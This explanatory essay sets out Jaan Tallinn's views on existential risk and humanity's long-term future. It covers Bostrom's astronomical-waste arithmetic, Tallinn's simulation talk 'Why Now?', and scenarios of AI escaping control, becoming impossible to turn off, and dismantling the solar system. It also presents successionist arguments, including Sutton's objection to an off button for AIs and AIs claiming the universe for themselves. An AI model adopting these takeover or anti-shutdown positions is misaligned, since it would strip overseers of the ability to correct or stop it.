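# Jaan Tallinn on humanity's long-term future

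## Who Jaan Tallinn is and the ideas he starts from

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the internet telephone service Skype and later became one of the largest individual funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He believes that AI could drive humanity extinct, perhaps within years. In talks and interviews between 2012 and 2026, he has also described, piecemeal, what he thinks humanity stands to lose. Most of the concepts he uses to describe it come from philosophers and writers who were thinking about the far future before he took an interest in it, and his own position is easier to understand once theirs is clear.

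Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia. He told the online magazine Edge in about 2015 that he had expected a bleak career in a scientific institute, working out how to kill more Americans, but the Soviet Union collapsed before he could start one. By the time he began a physics degree in 1990, he and some classmates had sold a computer game to Sweden for about $5,000, and he worked on games for the next decade. When graphics cards made programming skill less important in games, he and his colleagues moved to internet software and met the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis. Together they made Kazaa, a file-sharing network that got them into legal trouble, and then Skype, which began in late 2002 as a plan for sharing Wi-Fi. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in 2005. He credits physics with teaching people to look at the world neutrally, and has noticed that many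 physicists are among those who study existential risk.

Tallinn was still at Skype when he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher in California. In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that this was in 2008 or possibly 2007, but the Edge account places it during a lawsuit in 2009. Yudkowsky argued that powerful AI would not turn out well by default and that people would have to work to make it go well. Tallinn wrote software that collected the essays from a shared blog, sorted them by date and cut each comment thread at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He then sent Yudkowsky a cold email, and the two met in 2009. Tallinn began by donating money, then introduced the scattered groups in the field to one another. He eventually co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, with the philosopher Huw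 Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and a couple of years later the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark leads. He also invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. By his own description, he took other people's arguments, restated them in his own words and lent them the credibility he had earned at Skype.

### Existential risk, longtermism and the cosmic endowment

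An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. In the Edge talk, Tallinn sorts such risks into natural ones, such as supervolcanoes and very large asteroids, and technological ones. He argues that natural risks have stayed roughly level throughout human history, while technological risks grow with the power of technology.

Even a war that killed billions of people would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild. Tallinn left nuclear war out of his three leading existential risks for this reason in *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He thought it very plausible that enough people would survive a nuclear winter to restart civilisation.

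*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This groups extinction, in which everyone dies, with a permanent loss of potential, in which perhaps nobody does. Two of Bostrom's figures show why. Suppose that an average star can support ten billion people, and that humanity could in time have settled ten trillion stars. If humanity were confined to one star for ever, it would have one ten-trillionth of its possible population. Measured against the whole future, that loss is almost exactly as large as extinction, and neither can be undone. For the people alive at the time, though, the two outcomes are very different. The grouping therefore rests on the judgement that the unlived future makes up a large part of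 what is bad about the end of humanity.

Bostrom's definition also covers intelligent life from Earth other than humans, so it may not count the replacement of humanity by a flourishing machine civilisation as a catastrophe. Tallinn clearly would count it as one. On Manifold, he described a future in which AI no longer needs people as very negative from the human perspective, and compared it to the way humans have driven other species extinct.

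Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most lives may be lived then. The number of lives depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads, which is why longtermists are interested in the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could one day reach and use. Bostrom's paper opens by describing how this endowment is already being lost, as stars heat empty space and energy vanishes into black holes, when an advanced civilisation could be using that energy to support worthwhile lives.

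### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom wanted a lower bound on what humanity forgoes for as long as it stays at home. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated that it has about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). A civilisation with very advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Hence:

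10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds

These minds would all be running at once. If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century that settlement is delayed. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so his inputs give closer to 3 × 10²⁸. He rounded up, and his later "more than 10²⁹" slightly overstates his own figures. The difference hardly matters at this scale, and Bostrom himself says that the exact numbers are not the point.

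The people in that sum are simulations. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom gives a second version with ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean losing over ten trillion potential lives (the division gives about thirty trillion). Both versions are more cautious than Milan Ćirković's earlier estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. Bostrom did not want to rely on that estimate because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy productively.

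On these numbers, an invention that brought settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity, at least for a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Bostrom still concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. A delay loses only the time it lasts, whereas an existential catastrophe loses everything that would have come after it, and galaxies last for billions of years. He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

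He does not show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the usable future lasts one billion years and produces lives at a steady rate, one per cent of it is 10 million years' worth of lives. A civilisation could therefore wait 10 million years for the extra percentage point and still break even. If its survival was already doubtful, it could wait longer, because the delay would use up years it might never have had, while the gain in safety would stay the same. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause would lose at most one in a hundred million of those lives.

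The break-even delay is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10³⁸ people or 10²³, because the population multiplies both the loss from waiting and the gain from safety. The size of the population does matter when comparing existential risk reduction with more ordinary ways of helping people.

Bostrom's rule is to maximise the chance that settlement eventually happens, which does not make delay good in itself. If pausing one technology left the world exposed to another danger for longer, and so raised the overall risk even slightly, the same calculation would count heavily against the pause.

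The conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which Bostrom states. Future lives have to be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because people commonly think present lives are. Value has to add up across people, so that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy. It also has to count the same whenever it occurs, though he allows some departure from both assumptions. The stars have to be unclaimed, which he notes is less certain the larger the region considered. It also has to be a loss when a person who might have existed never does.

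That last assumption is the most contested, and Bostrom ends the paper by considering what follows without it. On a "person-affecting" view, obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut an average of 40 years, on his estimate, from the lives of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. He considers that loss broadly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk a very important concern but not one that overrides the others.

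However, some people now alive might live long enough, through advances in medicine, to enjoy a settled universe, and Bostrom thinks it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1%. If so, the stakes for them could be astronomical as well. But these people are ageing, so anyone who cares chiefly about them has to weigh the danger of a species-wide catastrophe against the deaths that come with going slowly. A utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally does not face this trade-off.

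The argument has since become part of the standard case for longtermism. *An animated introduction to longtermism feat Robert Miles*, the script of an explanatory video, goes through it after a short account of the philosopher William MacAskill's case for a strong form of the view. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase "astronomical waste" to support longtermism typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom, who coined it as his title, meant the loss from delay.

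### How much of this Tallinn has adopted

Tallinn is familiar with this literature. He calls Bostrom a friend, and in the 2021 interview he repeatedly deferred to *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. In the Edge talk he said he works on the subject because he is "a convinced consequentialist", someone who thinks people should model the consequences of their actions and choose the actions with the best outcomes.

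Tallinn's consequentialism is only part of the case for Bostrom's conclusion, because a consequentialist may still hold that merely possible people do not matter, or that distant benefits count for less than near ones. He does not address either question there. He does mention the long-term future, but as an open problem, saying that humanity does not know what it really wants from it.

Tallinn came closest to Bostrom's vocabulary in a 2021 interview with Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute. Perry worried that longer lifespans might keep tyrants in power indefinitely, and Tallinn agreed that stable global totalitarianism would be a form of existential risk "to the degree that it is going to cut off humanity's future potential". That is the second half of Bostrom's definition in slightly different words, and it shows that Tallinn's idea of existential catastrophe includes futures in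 which people survive.

His use of "long-termists" in the same conversation is easier to misread. He was describing a quarrel he had watched during two years on the European Commission's expert group on AI. On one side were people who study AI systems already in use. On the other were the "long-termists", who try to anticipate future systems and whom their rivals accused of having fallen for science fiction. In this sense, the term refers to thinking years or decades ahead, not to a view about the moral weight of people who might live millions of years from now. Perry was the one who introduced "long-termism" in its philosophical sense, in connection with a comparison of Derek Parfit's.

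Tallinn appears never to have publicly called himself a longtermist or put a number on future lives. He does neither in the Edge talk or the long interviews of 2021 and 2026. The figures he gives on Manifold are for how soon dangerous AI might arrive and how likely it is to end badly. Asked there about his main concern, he answered that people will not live very long now. When Perry asked him in 2021 for an idea that motivates his work, he cited a thought from Ord's book that earlier generations had hard lives and still built an amazing world, and that letting AI destroy it would let them down.

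Tallinn may still value a vast future, but all of this makes him hard to place in Bostrom's scheme, and his views on ageing add to the difficulty. In 2021 he called it "a humanitarian disaster that so many people die every day" and said he favoured extending life. In Bostrom's analysis, that kind of concern gives people a reason to hurry. Yet in the same interview Tallinn wanted humanity to gain more time before advanced AI.

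By December 2026 Tallinn was calling for a moratorium on further training of AI models, with existing ones remaining in use, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), which was based on a BBC interview. A utilitarian could use Bostrom's calculation to defend such a pause if it lowered the overall risk. Tallinn argued that humanity could face extinction in the coming years if AI slips out of human control, a reason that does not depend on anyone ever settling another star.

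## Why he thinks this century matters to the universe

Tallinn describes AI on a scale of billions of years, though he may not have put a number on future lives. In 2012 he gave versions of a talk called "The Intelligence Stairway" in Vancouver and Sydney. A notice of the Sydney talk from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *The Intelligence Stairway* (2012), reports his belief that the impact of AI had "reached a crucial threshold". The Vancouver abstract, *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (2012), starts the stairway about 4 billion years ago, when self-replicating physical systems appeared and began evolution. Tallinn treats evolution as a set of competing processes that optimise for whatever copies itself best. Evolution produced humans, whose technology gave them more power to shape the world than evolution had. Computers smarter than their makers might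 be the next step, and Tallinn warned that it could arrive as a sudden ecological catastrophe.

He saw two ways to avoid this. Developers could build AI that collaborates with people, or they could confine AI to narrow domains and follow a safety protocol so that nobody built a general AI by accident. He thought the second was more pragmatic, but developers went on to build general systems. By 2023, he was talking about "increasingly generally competent minds" in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

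In the same interview he said that humans had been in charge of the planet for roughly 100,000 years, and that these might be the last years of that period. They might even be the end of a 4-billion-year period of self-replicators, if AI took apart the solar system, and then the rest of the universe, atom by atom and rebuilt it. He was unsure whether self-replicators would continue after that. An AI that spread by copying itself would arguably be one, so the longer period might not end even if all biological life did.

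In *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays on AI, Brockman (2019) writes in a one-line summary of Tallinn's chapter, "Dissident Messages", that continued progress in AI could set off "a change of cosmic proportions", a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. The process could kill everyone without leaving Earth, so the word "cosmic" adds a claim about how much physical power AI could acquire.

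### Barely clever enough

In 2021 Tallinn said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that, at astronomical scales, probably the most important fact about humanity is that "we are minimum viable super intelligence builders". The phrase adapts the software term "minimum viable product", which means the most basic version that works. He argued that if humans were slightly less clever they could not build a superintelligence, and if they were much cleverer they would probably have built one already. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that humans are unable to build one after all.

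Tallinn added that it is probably easier to build an unaligned AI, one that does not pursue what its makers want, than an aligned one. Building a superintelligence safely would therefore take more ability than building one at all, and a civilisation that starts as soon as it can build one will probably not yet be able to do so safely. Tallinn did not estimate how much more ability it would need.

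He therefore wanted to increase humanity's "margin of error" before anyone switches such a system on, using the phrase as engineers do, to mean how much can fail before the whole system does. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Tallinn recalled that they found a threefold margin, but that they later miscalculated the yield of a thermonuclear weapon. Builders who are only just capable of the job don't have a margin wide enough to absorb a mistake like that.

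Making people more intelligent could gain some margin. Tallinn thought that augmentation, including uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), might do more good than harm. He was less impressed by plans for faster connections between brains and machines, because he reckoned that humans think between a million and a billion times more slowly than an AI would. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson's joke that this is like trying to make horses competitive with cars by using stronger ropes. But he did not expect uploading to arrive before AI built from scratch.

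The argument's weak point is its emphasis on cleverness. Human brains have changed little over the 100,000 years Tallinn has in mind, while knowledge and tools have changed enormously. A slightly duller species might also reach the same point, given another few thousand years. If so, humanity could widen its margin by learning more before it builds powerful AI, without anyone becoming smarter. That would work only if people learned about safety faster than they learned to make AI powerful, and the two are hard to separate. Tallinn said on Manifold in 2026 that much technical safety research had ended up helping to make AI more capable.

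### A hundred degrees

Tallinn returned to the ecological danger in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), an interview at a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He said that if the environment changed by a hundred degrees, humans would "go extinct in a matter of minutes". That is a tiny change in astronomical terms, since deep space is at about −270°C and the surface of the Sun is at about 5,500°C. Humans can live only in a small part of that range, and they also need breathable air, liquid water and crops. An AI does not need these things, so Tallinn asked why it should preserve them.

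An AI would care about temperature to some extent, because today's chips would fail in air a hundred degrees hotter. But it would be protecting its machines, which don't need oxygen and have many parts that would corrode less without it.

Elsewhere in Brockman's collection, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that no law of complex systems forces intelligent agents to become "ruthless megalomaniacs". Tallinn's argument does not depend on such a law. He told Edge that he worries less about AI being malevolent than about it being very competent at steering the world towards something people do not quite want. He does have to assume that an AI could control enough industry to alter the planet, that nobody could stop it, and that its makers, working with humanity's thin margin of error, had failed to give it a reason to care about human survival.

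The damage could also begin well short of a hundred degrees. On Manifold, Tallinn described an economy that increasingly serves AI, in which data centres outcompete farms for land and people might starve.

He also had a political reason for talking about the environment. In 2018 he thought unemployment was the strangest effect of AI that people could discuss in respectable company, and he wanted to push the conversation further. Arguments about social values tend to divide countries. He gave the example of the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 set of AI guidelines, whose principle on human rights could keep Chinese participants from joining. But everyone needs roughly the same air and temperature, so he hoped an environmental threat would be easier to discuss globally.

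### "Why Now?"

If AI could transform the universe, people alive today are living at an extraordinary moment, which Tallinn found suspicious. His talk *Why Now?* (2012), given at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machine superintelligence, begins with a story he heard from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality. If you win a lottery at odds of about one in ten, you should be glad, but if the odds were one in 10⁶⁰, you should assume that you have misunderstood the rules.

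The talk is a cartoon about a programmer called Fred. He sees a professor on television predict that self-improving computers will eventually turn all the matter in the universe into more computers. The professor calls this the most important moment since the Big Bang and says that programmers will decide how it turns out. Fred, who is helping to develop the next generation of computers, sets off to find the professor and check his theory for errors. Along the way, he gradually learns an explanation for his apparent luck.

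The first part of Tallinn's argument comes from a driver in a traffic jam, who tells him about a paper by Bostrom on why the next lane seems to go faster. Slow lanes hold more cars, and each car spends longer in them, so a randomly chosen moment of driving is more likely to be spent in a slow lane. Tallinn extends this to life in general, saying that people should expect their experiences to be of a common kind. This is his version of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that an observer is in a particular position.

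Next, Tallinn argues that a mind is an algorithm. Brains are made of atoms that follow rules, so a computer could in principle calculate what they do, and a mind running on different hardware would probably feel no different. Quantum physics adds randomness, but computer models can include that too. In the cartoon, scientists secretly duplicate Fred and his room for a day and then merge the copies, and Fred notices nothing. Tallinn concludes that it makes no sense to ask which room Fred was in, because he was in both. The same would apply to people whose exact copies live in distant parts of a very large universe.

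Tallinn also considered Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their past, those that survive almost never run them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He thought the first option too pessimistic and the second hard to believe, since people already simulate the universe and a superintelligence might have to run simulations to plan. His doubt about the first option is consistent with his fear of extinction, because the simulators he imagines are superintelligences, and an AI that had killed its makers could still run simulations.

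To explain why they would choose this century, Tallinn supposes that superintelligences want to talk to one another but are too far apart, some so far that light could never pass between them. Since a mind is a computation, one superintelligence could simulate another and talk to the simulation. If the other did the same, the result could be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

It would first have to find someone worth talking to. Tallinn imagines it trying out many possible superintelligences and saving effort by simulating any shared history only once. It runs one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, goes back a step, changes something and runs it forward again. Then it goes back two steps, and so on. Programmers call this a tree search. If every history splits in two at each step, ten steps produce 1,024 versions of events from one starting point, and those final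 versions make up about half of everything simulated. The moments just before superintelligence would therefore be simulated most often, so Fred should not be surprised to find himself there.

Tallinn and Hanson later repeated their summit talks in London. According to the announcement Hanson quotes in *Em Econ, London Style*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described both talks as refutations of the saying that there is nothing new under the sun.

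When an audience member asked about "Why Now?" on Manifold in April 2026, Tallinn called it the most fun presentation he had ever given. In his short version, mature civilisations that are out of reach of one another's signals try to communicate by simulating each other, so they have to model how each of them came about. He concluded that the 21st century is a "very attractive place to simulate". He left out the tree search, the part of the talk that explained why moments like ours should be so numerous.

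The same kind of situation appears in one of Tallinn's favourite short stories, Scott Alexander's "The Demiurge's Older Brother". As he described it to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, a newly awakened AI realises that it may not be the first, and asks what norms it should follow if it belongs to a society of such minds. Tallinn said that human ethics arose partly because tribes with norms outcompeted tribes without them, and that something similar might happen among AIs. He thought the story made a plausible case that moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, might be true "in some very interesting sense". But the norms that superintelligences adopt towards one another might not benefit humans.

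### Would a simulator bother with us?

The tree search may put most simulated people too close to the arrival of superintelligence. If the number of versions doubled every year, the final year before superintelligence would contain about a million times as many simulated people as the year two decades earlier, so it would still be strange for Tallinn's audience to find itself in 2012. The gap shrinks if superintelligence is now only a few years away, but a simulator that branched every second would put nearly everyone in the last few seconds. Slower branching would fit better. With one doubling every fifty years, our century would contain many more simulated people than the Middle Ages, and 2012 would be an unremarkable date. Tallinn gives no rate, and it is unclear why an efficient searcher would choose a slow one.

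The argument also depends on whose experiences count. Tallinn estimates that the era after superintelligence lasts at least a trillion trillion times longer than the era before it. If the minds of that later era count, and the simulators spend most of their effort on them, it is still surprising to be a human living before superintelligence. Tallinn avoids this problem by counting only human experiences, but he does not defend that choice. Future humans would count too, if humanity survived.

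A popular rule for this kind of reasoning, the self-indication assumption, gives his argument less support than it seems to. The rule favours possible worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain in exactly your position:

adjusted probability of a world ∝ prior probability × number of observers in your position

Suppose a simulated history branches into a tree over four stages, with one, two, four and then eight civilisations, and we are at the fourth stage. A world with eight separate histories from start to finish would also have eight civilisations at our stage, and so would a tree that continues to a fifth stage. The rule therefore multiplies the probabilities of all three by the same amount, and gives us no evidence that we are in a tree or at the end of one.

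Tallinn's four-stage tree needs 15 simulated stages, against 32 for the separate histories and 31 for the longer tree. But a simulator that made up the past from statistics and ran only the fourth stage would need just eight, so favouring the tree because it needs less computing would also be a reason to drop its first three stages.

Another, simpler response to Salamon's lottery story is to doubt that a singularity is coming. Tallinn did not choose this response in 2012, saying that he might have misunderstood the universe but not the singularity. The progress of AI since then has made his choice look better, though that evidence is independent of anthropic reasoning.

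### Whether his concern depends on it

Tallinn's fear of AI is not based on the simulation hypothesis. "Why Now?" assumes the singularity, so it cannot be a reason to expect one. At the end of the talk he called everything in it "just a hypothesis". In 2021 he mentioned the simulation hypothesis to the Future of Life Institute only as an example of the strange considerations that unknown risks might include.

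His reasons for concern are more practical, and would be just as serious if there were no simulations. He said in the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* that he was first persuaded by the argument that an AI able to improve itself might become impossible to turn off. He told Edge that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, and that nobody should want to end up in the position of gorillas. On Manifold, he worried most about AI that could maintain itself without people.

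In a 2012 talk, Tallinn gave two reasons to keep acting as if the world were physical even if we discovered that we live in a simulation. The simulators presumably care about the results, so our actions could affect their world. Some of our copies may also be in the original universe, where a mistake would have cosmic consequences and nobody would be supervising. He borrowed a comparison from Michael Vassar, who helped inspire the talk: if you believe you are Napoleon, you should act like him even though most people who believe it are in mental institutions, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right. Tallinn's own case is stronger than this comparison because exact copies in a deterministic world all make the same choice, whereas a patient's choices have no effect on what Napoleon does.

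His view of minds gives a third reason, which he did not state explicitly. If a mind feels the same on any hardware, people in a simulation also have lives to lose.

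## Which outcomes he fears most and what he would call a good future

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2021, Tallinn explained why nuclear war was not among his leading existential risks. He partly remembered a saying, which he thought might be Bertrand Russell's, that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is not 1%. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, told him it was Derek Parfit's and explained that extinction also prevents all the life that would have come from Earth in the deep future. Tallinn replied, "Right, right," and they went on to discuss how likely a nuclear war was to kill everyone.

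Parfit, a British philosopher, made the comparison near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war, since that war accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the first war might have almost all of human history ahead of them.

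In a world of eight billion people, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills another 80 million. If only the people alive at the time count, the first step is 99 times worse. Parfit can rank the second step as worse only if it also involves some other loss, such as the loss of future people's happiness or of the future of art and science.

Tallinn used the comparison to separate terrible disasters from existential ones. He thought even a thousand survivors, about one person in eight million, might be enough to rebuild civilisation. On this view, a disaster is existential if it leaves nobody to start again. It is less clear that he accepts Perry's reason, which concerns the next billion years, because his reply of "Right, right" is weak evidence of agreement.

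Tallinn also fears extinction because it would let our ancestors down, an idea from Ord's *The Precipice*. He told Perry that if people let an AI loose and it destroys the atmosphere, those ancestors' efforts "would have been for nothing".

This argument also makes the last 1% special, since a few survivors could still inherit what earlier generations built. It doesn't count anyone who has yet to be born, so people who reject Bostrom's calculations can accept it. But it doesn't show that the stakes are astronomical, because extinction would let our ancestors down about as badly if humanity would otherwise have lasted a thousand years as if it would have lasted a billion. "For nothing" is also too strong, since a medieval farmer who kept her children fed succeeded at that whatever happens this century.

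### Tyranny and longer lives

Tallinn counts lasting global totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe "to the degree" that it cuts off humanity's potential. A regime that ruled the world for three centuries, about four times as long as the Soviet Union lasted, would be horrific, but it would not meet this definition if people could still build something good after it fell.

Perry worried that longer lives would remove one of the ways tyrannies end. Tallinn replied that letting people die is "a really drastic measure" for avoiding that. He asked whether a society where nobody died of old age would decide to kill everyone who reached 80. He added that life expectancy has risen for centuries, so it would be odd if today's figure were the best one. He admitted that very old leaders might do some harm, but he liked a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum,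 that leaders who remembered the last 800 years could be useful. When Perry mentioned mind uploading, Tallinn said that backups of people would be great.

His thought experiment shows that nobody would choose death as a constitutional safeguard, but death could still be useful as one. A society without ageing could introduce term limits, but tyrants ignore them, and no tyrant has so far escaped death. Even so, a regime often survives its ruler's death. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice.

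AI may pose a more serious risk of permanent lock-in than medicine does. In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that governments could use AI to censor dissent automatically and detect disloyal thoughts, which might make a permanent, worldwide lock-in feasible for the first time. He adds that people might not notice when it happened.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

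Tallinn is much less worried about s-risks. When an audience member asked about them on Manifold in April 2026, he answered "Not a lot", partly because such a future seemed a very narrow target to hit. He did not elaborate, but the usual argument is that most errors in an AI's goals would lead to everyone's death, because an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to keep them alive. It would cause suffering on purpose only if its goals concerned conscious beings and were wrong in a particular way.

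He also mentioned game theory and decision theory, and said that people who fixate on s-risk may become dysfunctional. He recalled a recent walk with someone who would rather suffer forever than not exist, and said that anyone with that attitude is invincible. His point was probably that a blackmailer who can cause suffering has the most power over those who dread it most. That is a good reason not to let that dread control your decisions, but it doesn't make the outcome less likely. The outcome could become more likely if AIs with conflicting goals threatened one another this way and some carried out their threats.

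Suffering can also be a by-product. Factory farmers want cheap meat, and the animals' distress does not help them produce it. A civilisation of AIs might run enormous numbers of conscious programs as workers or test subjects, with as little concern for how they felt. In Tallinn's "Why Now?", superintelligences repeatedly simulate human history, presumably including its wars and plagues.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought, accepts that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on people's values and how much they can do about the problem. Because he is uncertain about ethics, he would weigh suffering about four to ten times as heavily as happiness. Suppose that humanity's survival carries a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as the best feasible one has happiness, and otherwise leads to a future worth 10% of the best.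 If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, that 1% chance cancels the entire expected benefit of surviving.

MacAskill still tentatively ranks work on s-risks below work on making good futures better. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones, and he notes that many of the people most concerned about s-risks have concluded they are "clueless" about how to reduce them. This is a better argument for Tallinn's priorities than the narrow target argument, because it holds even if the target is wider than Tallinn thinks.

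### "80, 80% doomed"

In the same interview on Manifold, Tallinn said that he tries not to give a probability of doom because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or sabotage his own attempts to lower the number. He instead gave a figure for a hypothetical world in which he gave up on AI risk completely and spent his time on something like dancing, his hobby. In that world, he said, we are probably "like 80, 80% doomed or something".

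Because of that condition, the number is not his estimate for the actual world. That estimate should be lower if he believes his work helps, though he told the same audience that it is far easier to be sure of having an impact than of having a good one. He did not say how much lower, give a date, or say whether "doomed" covers anything besides extinction.

He also gave a reason for hope. Before anyone builds a superintelligence that humans are powerless against, an AI that is barely able to sustain itself or do massive damage might be tempted to try. Events could then go very differently from what people predict when they reason about an all-powerful AI.

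### Good "by human lights"

Another questioner on Manifold asked whether Tallinn sympathised with people who believe in something bigger than humankind and want to align themselves with a cosmic trend. Tallinn thought the idea mostly misguided, though he did not want to dismiss it fully, especially since his friend Bostrom seemed to have "pivoted" towards it. He said that human values are what we have, and that someone who describes a future that is a horrible dystopia "by human lights" and calls it something bigger is very confused. He grew up in the Soviet Union, which he described as a dystopia ruled by lofty-sounding abstract ideas, and has been sceptical of all such ideas since. The published transcript attributes the start of this answer to the questioner, but the later part about growing up in the Soviet Union is plainly Tallinn's.

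Tallinn said that the future could be grand and contain transcendent beings, provided that it was also good by human standards. He would welcome backups and uploads, so he evidently does not require people to stay as they are.

It is hard to decide whose judgement of a good future should count. Soviet planners were human too, and many of them thought they were building a good society. Tallinn may mean the judgement of the people who have to live in the result, which would rule out most of what the planners did. But most people in the past accepted things that now look monstrous, and people today may be making mistakes just as bad. Judging the future by what humans would value after long reflection could correct those mistakes, but that standard would be more abstract, and Tallinn distrusts abstraction.

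He has said little about what a good future would contain. Asked in 2026 what he pictures, he replied that processes smarter than he is will dominate the future, so it is very hard to tell how it will unfold. He thought that in a positive future "we would slow down a lot" and adopt the AI tools that already exist, but the published transcript breaks off mid-sentence at that point. In 2021 he had told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted more time for research on alignment and for building better tools, perhaps including narrow AIs, and that he was keen for AI companies to work on eradicating diseases. In 2023 he complained to The Cognitive Revolution that the labs had sensible discussions about the need to be careful but never said when that would be.

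### Worthy successors

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. On Manifold, Tallinn guessed that they make up 10% or 15% of the people at the core of some big AI labs. He recalled a fairly well-known researcher telling him not to worry because humans are a "disposable species". As far as Tallinn could tell, the researcher was at peace with his own children dying too.

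The view has more thoughtful defenders. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher Richard Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He sees nothing sacred about human DNA. Every generation gives way to another, after all, and parents usually hope their children will surpass them. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a being so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place.

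Faggella's idea is strongest when combined with a belief most people hold, that a human life matters more than a frog's. Many would explain this belief by the richness of human experience. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a future being capable of vastly more happiness than we are. By the same reasoning, its interests might outweigh ours. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must find another reason to rank humans above frogs, or admit to favouring humans because they are human.

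Tallinn could reply that the labs are not on course to build such a being. He told Manifold he had noticed that people in Asia, including China, tend to confuse competence with consciousness and assume that AIs will become more capable until they wake up and are just like us. He called this deluded. A very capable AI might experience nothing. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the writer Scott Alexander has similar doubts. Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, if they were separate individuals rather than something like a hive mind, and if they cared about art and philosophy. He notes that an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would still study physics to get better at making them, but might have no use for music.

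Faggella could agree with all of this, since a successor without experience would not be worthy. The harder case is a successor that really is better. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* compares this to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, and the llamas becoming clever and morally good, peacefully sterilising the chimpanzees and taking over the planet. That would differ in kind from chimpanzees evolving into humans, even if it produced more happiness. The essay defends preferring our actual descendants on these grounds, though it accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

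*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* goes further, arguing that people are allowed to have goals "just because you have them", even if someone else proves that other goals are optimal. A commenter on the essay asks why AIs should not then claim the whole universe on the same basis. They could, and "by human lights" is no argument against them. But Tallinn is addressing the humans deciding what to build, who do not have to create a rival whose claims they would then need to answer.

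In a middle position, humanity would survive but give up much of its control. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to aligned, well-tested AIs whose values change as they reflect. This could produce a future that people would love, but the AIs could also reach conclusions that no human recognises as good. Tallinn's standard seems to require that humans could then say no.

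Bostrom's draft does not call for replacing humanity either. He argues that our civilisation is probably not alone, and that there may be simulators, distant superintelligences or gods, which he calls the cosmic host. They may have norms, as human societies do, and we could have selfish and moral reasons to respect them. Similarly, if you share a sleeping compartment with several people who all want the window open, perhaps you should leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. He concludes that we should build superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, and that it may be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail at all costs.

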